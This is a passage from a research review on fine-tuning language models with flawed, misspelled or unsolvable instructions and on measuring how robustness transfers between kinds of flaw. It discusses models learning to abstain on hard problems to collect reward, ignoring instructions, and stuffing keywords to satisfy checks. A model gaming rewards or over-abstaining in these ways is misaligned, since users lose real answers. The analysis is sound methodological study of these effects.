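The numerator is the gain from training on other flaws. The denominator is the gain when the training set also includes $j$, the flaw being tested. A share of 0 means that training on the other flaws did not help with $j$, and a share of 1 means that adding examples of $j$ would not have increased the gain. The share is negative if training on other flaws made the model worse at handling $j$. If even direct training on $j$ barely helps, the denominator is close to zero and the share means little.

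Published results allow a rough calculation of this sort, although they concern the layout of instructions and not flaws in them. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained models to write documents under many constraints. In structured tasks each constraint applied to one section, and in flat tasks every constraint applied to the whole document. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 0.604 on flat tasks before training, 0.805 after training on structured tasks only, and 0.896 after training on a mixture of both. The share is

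$$\frac{0.805 - 0.604}{0.896 - 0.604} \approx 0.69.$$

In the other direction, from flat to structured tasks, it is $(0.798 - 0.691)/(0.919 - 0.691) \approx 0.47$. So transfer between two kinds can differ by direction. Both values are probably too high, because the baseline is the untrained model rather than a clean-tuned control.

### Designing the comparison

In leave-one-kind-out training, the experimenter trains a model on every kind of flawed instruction but one, tests it on the kind left out, and repeats this for each kind. With MIRAGE's four kinds, that takes six models: the control, one trained on all four kinds, and four that each miss one. The test resembles the situation of a developer who has trained a model on the obvious flaws and worries about the next one.

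Single-kind training adds four more models, each trained on one kind of flawed guide and tested on all of them. It can show which kind produces the transfer. If training on incomplete guides alone helps with incorrect guides, but training on vague guides doesn't, the developer knows which data to collect. It can't replace the leave-one-out test, because in the rewriting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, single classes had no effect but combining them worked.

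Geirhos and colleagues used both designs. Their networks trained on all but one sort of distortion reached 11% to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, against about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Their network trained on undamaged pictures scored near chance on the same noise, so the transfer share is roughly 0.1. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 198 code models and included a control tuned on clean data for each base model. But they tested the models trained on a single type of disturbance only on disturbances at the same level, such as spelling or wording, so their design does not measure transfer between levels.

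All the models need the same amount of training, because a gain from longer training can be mistaken for a benefit of variety. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on uniform noise plus one other distortion, the networks improved on a few distortions they had never seen. But these networks had also trained for 200 passes through the data, twice as many as the single-distortion networks, and a network trained on uniform noise alone improved with the extra passes too. Longer training may therefore explain most of the gain.

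If one model trains on all four kinds of flawed instructions and another on only three, they can see the same total number of examples or the same number of each kind, but not both. With 1,200 examples each, the first model sees 300 of each kind and the second sees 400. Giving the second model 300 of each would leave it with less training overall. Fixing the total is usually better because it keeps general practice equal. In RL, the control, which trains on sound guides, may also learn less than the other models in the same number of steps, because every rollout may succeed in many of its groups, and those groups give no training signal. Reporting how many groups gave a signal would show whether this happened.

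The flaws should also be about equally severe, unlike those in MIRAGE's game. The experimenter can remove more steps or spoil fewer recipes until each kind of flaw lowers the untrained model's success by a similar amount.

Training on a range of severities also helps. Pyatkin and colleagues trained some models on numerical limits that didn't overlap with the test's, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models did worse than models trained on the test range, while models trained on a wider range did about as well as those or better. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect when the text to be replaced occurred several times in a string. With 500 training rules, models trained on a fixed number of occurrences scored at most 7% when tested on varied numbers, but a model trained on a mixture scored 62%.

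Finally, every trained model should attempt the same tasks with a sound guide and with no guide. If a model scores lower than the control with a sound guide, that indicates over-correction. The tasks without a guide help to identify an agent that has learned to ignore guides, because it will score about the same whether the guide is sound, flawed or absent. An agent that does better with a flawed guide than with no guide must still be using its correct parts.

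Tests should also include ordinary tasks unrelated to the training. The Tülu model that improved on IFBench fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of general responses to users. Pyatkin and colleagues show one response in which an over-trained model, asked about pricing flowers, repeats the required keywords over and over and never answers the question.

### A worked example with MIRAGE's four kinds

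The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter fine-tunes the six models on MIRAGE's game and tests each model on 100 tasks for each kind of flaw.

| Kind held out | Clean-tuned control | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 20% | 32% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Incomplete | 45% | 57% | 61% | 0.75 |
| Misaligned | 40% | 38% | 60% | −0.10 |
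| Underspecified | 60% | 63% | 64% | 0.75 |

For incorrect guidance, training on the other three kinds raises success by 12 points and training on all four raises it by 30, so the share is 12/30 = 0.4. Incomplete guidance has a higher share with the same 12-point gain, because direct training adds less. The share for underspecified guidance is just as high, but it comes from a gain of three points out of a total of four, which chance could easily produce. A report of such an experiment should therefore give the success rates as well as the shares.

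The 12-point gain on incorrect guidance is also uncertain. If the two models attempt separate, independent sets of 100 tasks, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100} + \frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{100}} \approx 0.061,$$

or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 24 points, and the corresponding interval for the share from about 0 to 0.8. The experiment could not distinguish strong transfer from almost none. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the standard error.

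Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the standard error too. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) applies every disturbance to the same 2,501 tool-use questions, so each comparison uses matching items. Suppose that, of the same 100 tasks in the invented experiment, both models solve 16, the trained model alone solves another 16, and the control alone solves 4. The gain is still 12 points, but its standard error falls to about 4.3 because the tasks that both models solve or both fail no longer add noise.

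These calculations account for chance in the choice of tasks but not in the training. Hill and colleagues trained five copies of their agent, differing only in their random starting point, on the grid version of the bed task. Success with held-out objects had a standard deviation of 14 points across the copies, even though training accuracy averaged 99%. A 12-point difference between two single training runs could also be due to chance, so the experimenter should repeat each run several times.

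Now suppose that, with sound guides, the control succeeds on 80% of tasks and the model trained without incorrect guides succeeds on 71%. If a fraction $p$ of the guides in use are incorrect and the rest are sound, the training raises the overall success rate only when $12p > 9(1-p)$, or when more than about 43% of guides are incorrect. Training that transfers to a held-out kind of flaw can therefore still make an agent worse overall if most of its instructions are good.

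### What can look like transfer

Even with a clean-tuned control and equal budgets, the held-out kind may overlap with the kinds used in training, as with the mismatched names that MIRAGE splits between two kinds. Overlap among the held-out kinds also makes transfer look broader than it is. *One Task, Many Interfaces* lists thirteen held-out types, but six of them use the same construction, giving the familiar tool name to a costlier or slower tool. A model that learned to compare stated costs and waiting times could improve on all six.

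One remedy is to vary the type of flaw and its location separately, using the grid by Xu and colleagues. An experimenter could test transfer to a new type by training on missing and redundant information in all four locations, then testing on incorrect information in the same locations. They could test transfer to a new location by training on all three types in three locations and testing on the fourth. Success on only the first test would suggest that the model had learned to examine particular parts of its input.

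Using the same program or language model to write both the training and test flaws can also create false transfer, because the two sets may share phrasing or layout unrelated to the flaws. In MIRAGE, for example, Fu and colleagues added landmarks to the guides with wrong tile counts, so an agent could learn to distrust the counts whenever a guide mentions landmarks. It would then appear to detect wrong counts without checking them.

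Results from Goldstein and colleagues show how much can depend on the source of the test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on LIFT-Train, their own data, and on IFTrain, the training constraints Pyatkin and colleagues wrote. The table gives the change in points on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
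| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Training on LIFT-Train produces a large gain on LIFT-Bench, which comes from the same generator, but almost none on the other four benchmarks. IFTrain also did best on IFBench, which has the same designers. Pyatkin and colleagues treat IFBench as outside the training domain because its constraints are new, whereas Goldstein and colleagues describe IFTrain as designed to mimic the constraints in IFEval and IFBench. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the constraints differ but their style and the way they are checked are similar. The training rewards also differ, so the generator can't explain the whole pattern. A stronger test for flawed guidance would use flaws made by a different program or collected from people's real mistakes.

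Research on deliberate attacks against image classifiers faced a similar problem. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argued that researchers mostly tested defences against one narrow family of attacks. They built a broader test, including four attacks they created, and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks they weren't designed to resist.

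If the correct response to every flaw in training and testing is to ask the user, an agent that always asks will appear to have transferred its training, even if it doesn't understand the flaws. The held-out set therefore needs some flaws that the agent should work around by itself. In MIRAGE, the shared correct response is to keep going and explore, so a model might improve on every kind of flaw just by being more persistent. Adding tasks that can't be completed without the user would show whether this had happened.

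The prompt can also cause gains that the experimenter credits to training. The warning that Fu and colleagues gave to untrained agents raised success with lost ingredients by 12 points, as much as the hypothetical gain above. If only the trained models receive such a warning, the comparison measures the effect of the warning as well as the training. Giving it to every model is fairer, but then the test doesn't show whether the agents would suspect a flaw on their own. The main test should therefore use the same ordinary prompt for all the models, with no hint that the guide might be wrong.

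## Training on scrambled and misspelled instructions

Deleting or misspelling words takes only a short program and no understanding of the task, so damaged wording is the easiest flaw to produce in bulk. It falls outside MIRAGE's four kinds of flaw because the instruction was sound before it was damaged. Researchers have studied damaged wording for longer than wrong advice, and some older experiments kept one whole kind of damage out of training and used it for testing.

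### Six ways to damage an instruction

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, combined three public collections of instructions and responses into a training set of 122,806 examples and damaged the instructions in six ways.

| Damage | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting stop words | Removes function words such as "the" and "of" | "Translate sentence French" |
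| Shuffling | Moves a quarter of the words | "following the Summarize paragraph" |
| Deleting words | Removes a quarter of the words at random | "Which has the correct adjective" |
| Replacing words | Replaces a quarter of the words with guesses by BERT, an older language model | "Which sentence has the following adjective order" |
| Inserting words | Adds BERT's guesses between existing words | "easier than to understand form better" |
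| Misspelling | Puts a typing error into a quarter of the words | "Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order" |

The three examples beginning with "Which" come from the same question, "Which sentence has the correct adjective order".

Alajrami and colleagues made five versions of the training set, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions damaged and the damage split evenly among the six types. They left the responses intact, along with any text the instructions referred to. They fine-tuned four open models on each version for one pass through the data, using Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The models tuned on the undamaged version were the controls.

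### What the damaged training changed

The effect was clearest on BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. These are the scores when every test instruction was damaged and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned with half damaged | Tuned with all damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama-8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
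| Qwen-72B | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama-70B | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

On damaged test instructions, Qwen-7B scored 4.2 points higher after training on half-damaged instructions than after training on clean ones. But it scored no higher than before any tuning, so the damaged examples mainly undid a loss that clean tuning had caused. Clean tuning caused no such loss on undamaged test instructions, where the untuned model scored 66.7 and the clean-tuned model 66.8. Fu and colleagues had this pattern in mind when they asked whether training only on perfect guidance makes a model more fragile.

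The evidence that clean tuning causes fragility comes from one model, Qwen-7B, under one style of prompting. For the other three models, clean tuning raised scores on damaged instructions by 1.5 to 2.7 points, and damaged tuning added at most another 0.7. When Qwen-7B had to answer directly, without written reasoning, it scored 14.5 on damaged instructions before tuning, 43.2 after clean tuning and 41.9 after half-damaged tuning. The untuned model scored only 31.0 on undamaged instructions in that format, so clean tuning may mostly have taught it to answer in the expected form.

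Gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, were smaller. With five worked examples in the prompt and every test instruction damaged, three of the models scored at most half a point higher than their controls, which were tuned on clean instructions. Llama-70B gained 1.4 points, from 71.4 to 72.8, after training on fully damaged instructions. It also gained 0.5 points on undamaged questions, so part of its advantage was a general improvement.

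Gaps this small are hard to interpret. Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but most are zero on undamaged tests. They therefore seem to have trained each model once and repeated only the testing, with fresh damage each time. If so, the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are even harder to trust. Untuned Qwen-7B scored 79.9 with no instructions damaged, 12.5 with a quarter damaged and 42.7 with all of them damaged. If the model always scores about 42.7 on damaged problems, it must have scored only about 2 on the undamaged problems in the quarter-damaged test. An error in assembling or scoring the mixed tests seems more likely than a real effect.

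### Why these results do not test transfer

Every damaged training set and every damaged test contained all six types of damage. The main results therefore show how training on a mixture affects performance on the same mixture. They cannot show whether training on shuffled words would make a model perform better on misspelled ones.

Alajrami and colleagues trained one Llama-8B model on instructions with stop words deleted and another on instructions with a quarter of the words shuffled. They tested both models only on undamaged prompts, so they did not measure whether training on one type of damage makes a model robust to the other five.

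Alajrami and colleagues also shuffled all the words in every training instruction. The model trained this way scored 62.3 on ordinary BBH prompts and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 for the control trained on clean instructions. These differences are about the size of the standard deviations, but the model did not need coherent instructions in training to perform well. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that it may infer the task largely from the accompanying text. If that text is a question followed by four options, for instance, the task is probably to choose one.

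If so, the model's apparent tolerance of damaged instructions may partly come from relying less on the instruction. This would barely lower benchmark scores, because most of the prompts also contained worked examples. It would matter more for an agent whose instruction asks for something unusual. Researchers could test for it by giving the model the same text with two different undamaged instructions and checking whether its answers differ.

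### Repairing an instruction before following it

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, had models repair an instruction in a separate step before the task began. They fine-tuned the models on 2,882 pairs of damaged and original texts to reproduce the original from the damaged version. At test time, the model repaired the instruction repeatedly until the text stopped changing, up to five times.

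The tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a review is positive. One program replaced words with supposed synonyms and another edited characters, and a search chose the edits that lowered accuracy most. The table shows the share of accuracy lost, averaged over Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large.

| Method | Lost to replaced words | Lost to character edits | Average reduction in loss |
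|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.4% | 7.7% | – |
| Repair without fine-tuning | 12.5% | 1.5% | 44.3% |
| Repair with fine-tuning | 7.2% | 3.0% | 59.2% |
| Alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% | 33.8% |

Alignment is the closest of these methods to training for tolerance. It uses the same training pairs, but teaches the model to represent a damaged instruction internally much as it represents the original, without rewriting it. Fine-tuned repair did better than alignment on both types of damage, but it also had examples in its prompt and several attempts.

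Agrawal and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training pairs, but both programs that damaged the test instructions had also produced some of those pairs. The repair prompt also warned the model that an attack might have altered the sentence. So the experiment shows that learned repair carries over to new tasks, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of flaw.

Learning to repair flawed instructions could still transfer differently from learning to tolerate them. A model learning tolerance has to learn which changes to disregard, and disregarding the order of letters doesn't help with a wrong letter. A model learning repair always has to produce a well-formed instruction, whatever the damage. Language models have already learned a lot about what such instructions look like, which is probably why repair worked fairly well without fine-tuning. A model that learned to repair misspellings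 might therefore also restore missing words.

Repair is limited because it, too, relies on what is usual. If a recipe omits a step, a repair model can add the step that similar recipes contain, but it makes this guess before the agent has looked around the kitchen. It may also over-correct by turning an unusual but correct instruction into a common one. Fine-tuned repair lowered average accuracy on undamaged instructions only from 80.1% to 79.1%, but those instructions were all conventional.

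### Older experiments that held out a kind of noise

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether a translation model trained on some kinds of spelling errors could handle others. They used three broad classes of error: words with all their letters scrambled, words with one letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, and real errors from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history. They trained models on each class and on combinations of classes, using the same number of sentences each time.

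Their French-to-English results include a complete leave-one-kind-out test, so the transfer share defined earlier applies directly. The scores are in BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The model trained on clean text scored 42.5 on clean text.

| Kind held out | Trained on clean text | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
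| Scrambled letters | 1.7 | 1.5 | 36.6 | −0.01 |
| Keyboard errors | 8.3 | 6.7 | 35.3 | −0.06 |
| Natural errors | 17.4 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 0.09 |

Training a single model on all three classes made it fairly good at each, so it had the capacity to learn them all. But training on any two classes barely improved performance on the third.

Robustness did transfer between types of scrambling, but only in one direction. A model trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.5 on words with two adjacent letters swapped, close to the 42.6 of a model trained on swaps. The model trained on swaps scored only 2.7 on fully scrambled words. Belinkov and Bisk found that the model trained on full scrambling gave nearly equal weight to each position in a word. It had apparently learned to ignore letter order, which helps with any reordering but not with letters that don't belong.

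Geirhos and colleagues trained image networks on distorted pictures and saw similarly narrow robustness. Later researchers found that both negative results depended partly on the training method.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used milder damage. It left 60% of words intact and applied each of four errors to 10% of words: a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a substituted letter or two swapped letters. This training raised the translation score on German test sentences with as many natural errors as possible from 12.5 to 23.3, while the score on clean text fell only from 34.2 to 33.5. Leaving deletions out of the mixture lowered the score on natural errors to 15.0, while leaving swaps out barely changed it.

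This model hadn't been trained on natural errors, but some of them were of a kind it had seen in training. Belinkov and Bisk had found that 32% of a sample of about 40 natural German errors were missing letters, and the model's training included deleted letters. The training made little difference when Karpukhin and colleagues tested on Reddit posts, where French writers shorten "catholique" to "catho". Such spellings are stylistic and don't resemble random typing errors.

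Rusak, Schott and colleagues reported in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that adding random noise to training images improved recognition under corruptions the network had not seen. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. Rusak's team also started from a pretrained network, tuned the strength of the noise and left half of each training batch clean. In a further version, a second network learned to generate the most confusing noise it could, and the gains extended to corruptions other than noise. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) still repeats the earlier finding of little or no generalisation to other distortions.

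The later results make transfer between kinds of damaged wording more plausible for today's language models, which also start from broad pretraining. These results suggest that an experiment with very heavy damage and no clean examples could miss such transfer. But neither Alajrami and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues ran the leave-one-out comparison that is possible with the translation data.

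### When the wording is legible but wrong

The meaning of a misspelled instruction can usually be recovered, and both tolerance and repair depend on this. Examples from Alajrami and colleagues show where recovery fails. Their Llama-70B model, trained on fully damaged instructions, answered the adjective question correctly when it contained misspellings or lacked stop words, but incorrectly when BERT had replaced "correct" with "following". The altered question is good English with no visible damage, but its meaning has changed. The model also failed when the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. These are single examples, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure its size.

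*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested several kinds of damage to training data, and typing errors did far less harm than wrong labels to a small Qwen2 model learning to classify reviews. The model scored 94.4% after clean training and 94.2% after training with typing errors at the study's highest noise level, 40%. When 40% of the labels were wrong, it scored 57.7%. The wrong labels were answers the model learned to give, not instructions, so the experiment doesn't test robustness to wrong advice.

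Getting better at reading scrambled or misspelled instructions may not help a model at all when the guidance is clearly written but wrong, like the invalid crafting recipe in MIRAGE's game.

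## Training on maths problems that cannot be solved

A maths problem can have clear, undamaged wording and still have no answer. For example, a model can't work out how much sponsors will pay a runner per kilometre if the problem doesn't give the length of the race. It can't find the length by exploring either, so it should abstain or ask. Several teams have trained models on problems like this and tested them on other unanswerable questions, some of them far from maths.

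Part of the motivation for training on unsolvable problems is that ordinary RL makes models worse at abstaining. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that models trained by RL on solvable problems became more likely to invent answers to unsolvable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, said "I don't know" to 30% of the unsolvable problems in one test before RL and to 8% afterwards. This happens because a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, so a model that doesn't know the answer can only score by guessing.

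### Five ways to make a problem unsolvable

Shi and colleagues started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from maths competitions. They asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make the problems unsolvable, and gave it five methods with examples.

| Method | Original problem | Unsolvable version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | Parents pledge money for each kilometre of a five-kilometre race | The length of the race is missing |
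| Make key information ambiguous | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones | She has "more than 20" white pebbles |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about an unrelated object | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share marbles; how many does Alex have? | How many does Johnson have? |
| Delete the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | "How?" |

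For each problem, o3-mini chose the most suitable method or left the problem unchanged. The resulting dataset is called SUM, for Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged 87% of o3-mini's changes correct. When a faulty change left a problem solvable, training rewarded the model for giving up on it.

The five methods cover more than one kind of flaw. Deleting information resembles MIRAGE's incomplete guidance, and making it ambiguous resembles underspecified guidance. Shi and colleagues could have trained on all but one kind of flaw and tested on the one left out, but they trained on the whole mixture and don't report scores by method.

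### A reward for saying "I don't know"

They replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions and extended the reward to cover them:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the problem is solvable and the answer is correct,} \\ 1 & \text{if it is unsolvable and the model says "I don't know",} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The clean-tuned control trained for the same 200 steps on solvable problems only. The table gives results for a general model with 7 billion parameters and a maths model with 1.5 billion. The first three rows show how often each model answered "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the rest show accuracy on solvable problems.

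| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, control | With 10% unsolvable | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, control | With 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (unsolvable maths) | 1% | 81% | 0% | 4% |
| SUM (unsolvable maths) | 1% | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| SelfAware (unanswerable general questions) | 1% | 94% | 16% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| MATH-500 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Olympiad problems | 25% | 23% | 23% | 22% |
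| Minerva (university level) | 24% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| AMC 2023 | 55% | 47% | 57% | 47% |

Two other models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions, and lost 5 and 4 points on GSM8K. The 1.5B model barely learned to abstain on maths. It may have abstained too rarely during training, since RL can reward only the responses a model produces. When unsolvable problems made up 30% of its training, it abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions on average, so it could learn to abstain.

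The loss on AMC 2023 is hard to interpret. The test has only 40 problems, and the 1.5B model lost ten points on it without learning to abstain, so much of the change may be chance. But the reward does give models a reason to give up on difficult problems. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability $u$, and would answer it correctly with probability $p$ if it were solvable. Saying "I don't know" earns $u$ on average, while answering earns $(1-u)p$. Abstaining therefore pays better whenever

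$$\frac{u}{1-u} > p.$$

If 10% of the training problems are unsolvable, a model that could not recognise them at all would set $u$ to 0.1 for every problem. It would still gain by abstaining on any problem it had less than an 11% chance of solving. So a model can learn to abstain on hard problems without looking for a flaw. Shi and colleagues don't report how often their models said "I don't know" to solvable problems. That rate would help show whether this happened.

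Larger shares of unsolvable problems raised abstention further but also lowered accuracy more. When half the training problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unanswerable questions, while its average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

### How new the test questions were

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because abstention improved on human-written problems and on questions outside maths. The evidence that the training makes models robust to a new kind of flaw is weaker than the scores suggest.

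UMWP is a set of unsolvable word problems labelled by people. The paper that introduced it inspired the five methods for making SUM, so testing on UMWP repeats kinds of flaw from training. The test does show that abstention carries over from problems that o3-mini altered to problems from another source, so the model cannot be relying only on o3-mini's phrasing.

SelfAware is less similar to the training problems, because none of its unanswerable questions is a maths problem with a missing number. They include where all aliens are located, as well as questions that are philosophical, purely subjective or about the future. But the right response is the same as in training, so a model that says "I don't know" out of habit would appear to understand the questions.

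The comparison also needs answerable general questions. SelfAware has 2,337 of them, but Shi and colleagues tested only its 1,032 unanswerable ones, and all their answerable tests were maths. A model that said "I don't know" to everything except maths would score 100% on SelfAware without lowering its scores on the other tests. The 7B model abstained more often on SelfAware than on SUM, the kind of problem it had trained on. That may be because questions about aliens are easier to recognise as unanswerable, but the results don't rule out that the model abstains on questions outside maths whether or not they can be answered.

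Every training question ended with an invitation to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The paper doesn't state that the test questions carried the same invitation, but they almost certainly did. The scoring counted only that exact phrase, and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced it for 30% of UMWP problems, which is unlikely without the invitation. A later team that reused the tests also describes the invitation as part of the evaluation procedure. The scores therefore measure how well models use the invitation, not whether they would object to a flawed question without it.

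### Rewarding a question above a refusal

"I don't know" is safer than an invented answer, but it doesn't tell the user what is missing. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called ACA-RL to train models to ask for the missing information or give an answer that depends on it.

The researchers first had to know which piece of information was missing from each problem. Their system splits a solvable problem into its background, conditions and question. A language model then writes the solution as a graph, with each condition or intermediate result linked to the results that depend on it. Following the links to the final answer identifies conditions the solution needs.

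One example is a contest with ten problems, where a correct answer gains 5 points and an incorrect one loses 2. Olivia answers every problem and scores 29. If she got $c$ right, then

$$5c - 2(10-c) = 29,$$

so $c = 7$. The point values lie on the path to this answer. The system removes them, leaving a contest in which correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them. It then rewrites the problem as fluent text and records what it removed. Another language model discards problems that still have an answer. It agreed with human judgements on 93% of a sample of 556.

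The training set has 120,000 of these altered problems, made by removing numbers, loosening relationships or swapping one entity for another. Some of the changes are debatable. For example, one original problem defines $[n]$ as the sum of the factors of any positive integer $n$ and asks for $11$. The altered version defines it only for integers below 10. Many people would extend the rule and answer 28, but the scoring counts that as inventing a definition.

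During training, another language model sorts each response to a flawed problem into one of five categories, and the category alone determines the reward. The examples below apply the categories to Olivia's contest.

| Response | Example | Reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing information | "How many points is each answer worth?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Answer conditionally | With $a$ points gained and $b$ lost, $c = (29+10b)/(a+b)$ | 0.6 | 75 |
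| Abstain | "The problem cannot be solved as stated" | 0.3 | 50 |
| State an assumption and answer | "Assuming 5 and 2 points, the answer is 7" | −0.3 | 25 |
| Silently invent the information | "The answer is 7" | −1.0 | 0 |

Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with answer-only RL, which used only solvable problems, and with "I don't know" training on the same flawed problems as ACA-RL. Their own test, the Missing-Premise Benchmark (MPB), has 274 human-checked problems. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model. The first three columns use the test scores above, and the last two give accuracy on solvable problems.

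| Training | MPB | UMWP | SUM | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.81 | 33.53 | 20.51 | 83.69 | 37.08 |
| Answer-only RL | 8.66 | 8.84 | 9.41 | 93.85 | 64.58 |
| "I don't know" training | 48.72 | 45.74 | 42.95 | 88.02 | 63.33 |
| ACA-RL | 51.73 | 51.50 | 46.91 | 91.50 | 64.16 |

The score of 48.72 is slightly below the 50 that a model would get by abstaining on every MPB problem. ACA-RL scored only 3 points higher than "I don't know" training, which is equivalent to 33 of the 274 responses moving up one category, for example from abstaining to giving a conditional answer. The advantage was larger for Qwen3-14B (57.20 against 49.43) and smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (53.56 against 51.29).

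The training reward and the test also rank responses in the same order. ACA-RL's reward placed questions above conditional answers and both above abstention, while nothing in the rival method's training favoured either over "I don't know", so ACA-RL was likely to have some advantage on the test. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with independent scoring. Their experiment does show that the form of the reward can change how models respond to the same flawed problems. Abstention appeared early in training, while questions and conditional answers became common more slowly.

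On GSM8K, ACA-RL recovered more than half of the accuracy that Qwen3-8B lost with "I don't know" training. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.43 on GSM8K with ACA-RL, lower than the 83.28 it scored with "I don't know" training and the 84.15 with answer-only RL.

### The source and share of flawed problems

Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on flawed problems from three sources, using the same amount of data each time. The sources were SUM, their own set, and problems built by following Treecut's method, which makes word problems unsolvable by removing one link in the chain of dependencies between quantities.

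| Source of flawed problems | MPB | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treecut | 15.41 | 94.01 | 67.50 |
| SUM | 47.35 | 91.05 | 59.58 |
| Tong and colleagues' own | 51.73 | 91.50 | 64.16 |

A rough transfer share can be calculated by dividing each dataset's gain over answer-only RL by the gain from training on the team's own problems. It is about 0.9 for SUM and 0.16 for Treecut. Training on Treecut therefore helped little on MPB, even though both involve word problems with missing information.

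One explanation is that SUM is more varied. It has five kinds of change, while Treecut has one, so a model might handle Treecut by learning a narrow cue. But SUM also overlaps more with the test, because Tong and colleagues took inspiration for their changes from the UMWP paper, as Shi and colleagues had. SUM, UMWP and MPB are therefore closely related, and good results across all three don't show robustness to three independent kinds of flaw. Separating the effect of variety from that of overlap would require a training set as varied as SUM but with different kinds of change.

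In a smaller experiment, the team varied the share of flawed problems, using 10,000 training examples and 100 steps.

| Share of flawed problems | MPB | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49 | 63.33 |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14 | 60.83 |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10 | 52.56 |

Going from 10% to 30% raised the MPB score by 15.5 points and lowered the score on each maths test by about 2.5 points. Going from 30% to 50% raised the MPB score by another 9.4 points but lowered each maths score by about 8 more. Tong and colleagues chose 30% as a compromise.

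### How much the invitation does

Tong and colleagues also measured "I don't know" scores on UMWP and SUM, adding the invitation to every question and marking each response right or wrong. The answer-only model scored 74.11 on UMWP this way, but only 8.84 on the five-category scale. Every response that abstains, asks or answers conditionally earns at least 50 on that scale, so at most 18% of the responses scored on it did any of these. The invitation must therefore have changed how the model responded to most of the problems.

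This makes the 1% abstention rate of Shi and colleagues' control look odd, since the control probably received the same invitation. The difference may come from training, where the control appears to have seen the invitation on every question, all of them solvable, so accepting it never earned a reward. The control may have learned to ignore the invitation, which would make the gap between it and the model trained on SUM unusually large. A control trained without the invitation would give a fairer comparison.

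The wording of the prompt matters as well. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested several models with a prompt that told them to say "I don't know" if they found a question unanswerable, then ask for what was missing or explain the problem. With this prompt and no further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 71.2% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. Before RL, Shi and colleagues' models averaged no more than about 20% across three tests of unanswerable questions. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but a good prompt may achieve much of what training on SUM did.

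### From maths to other subjects

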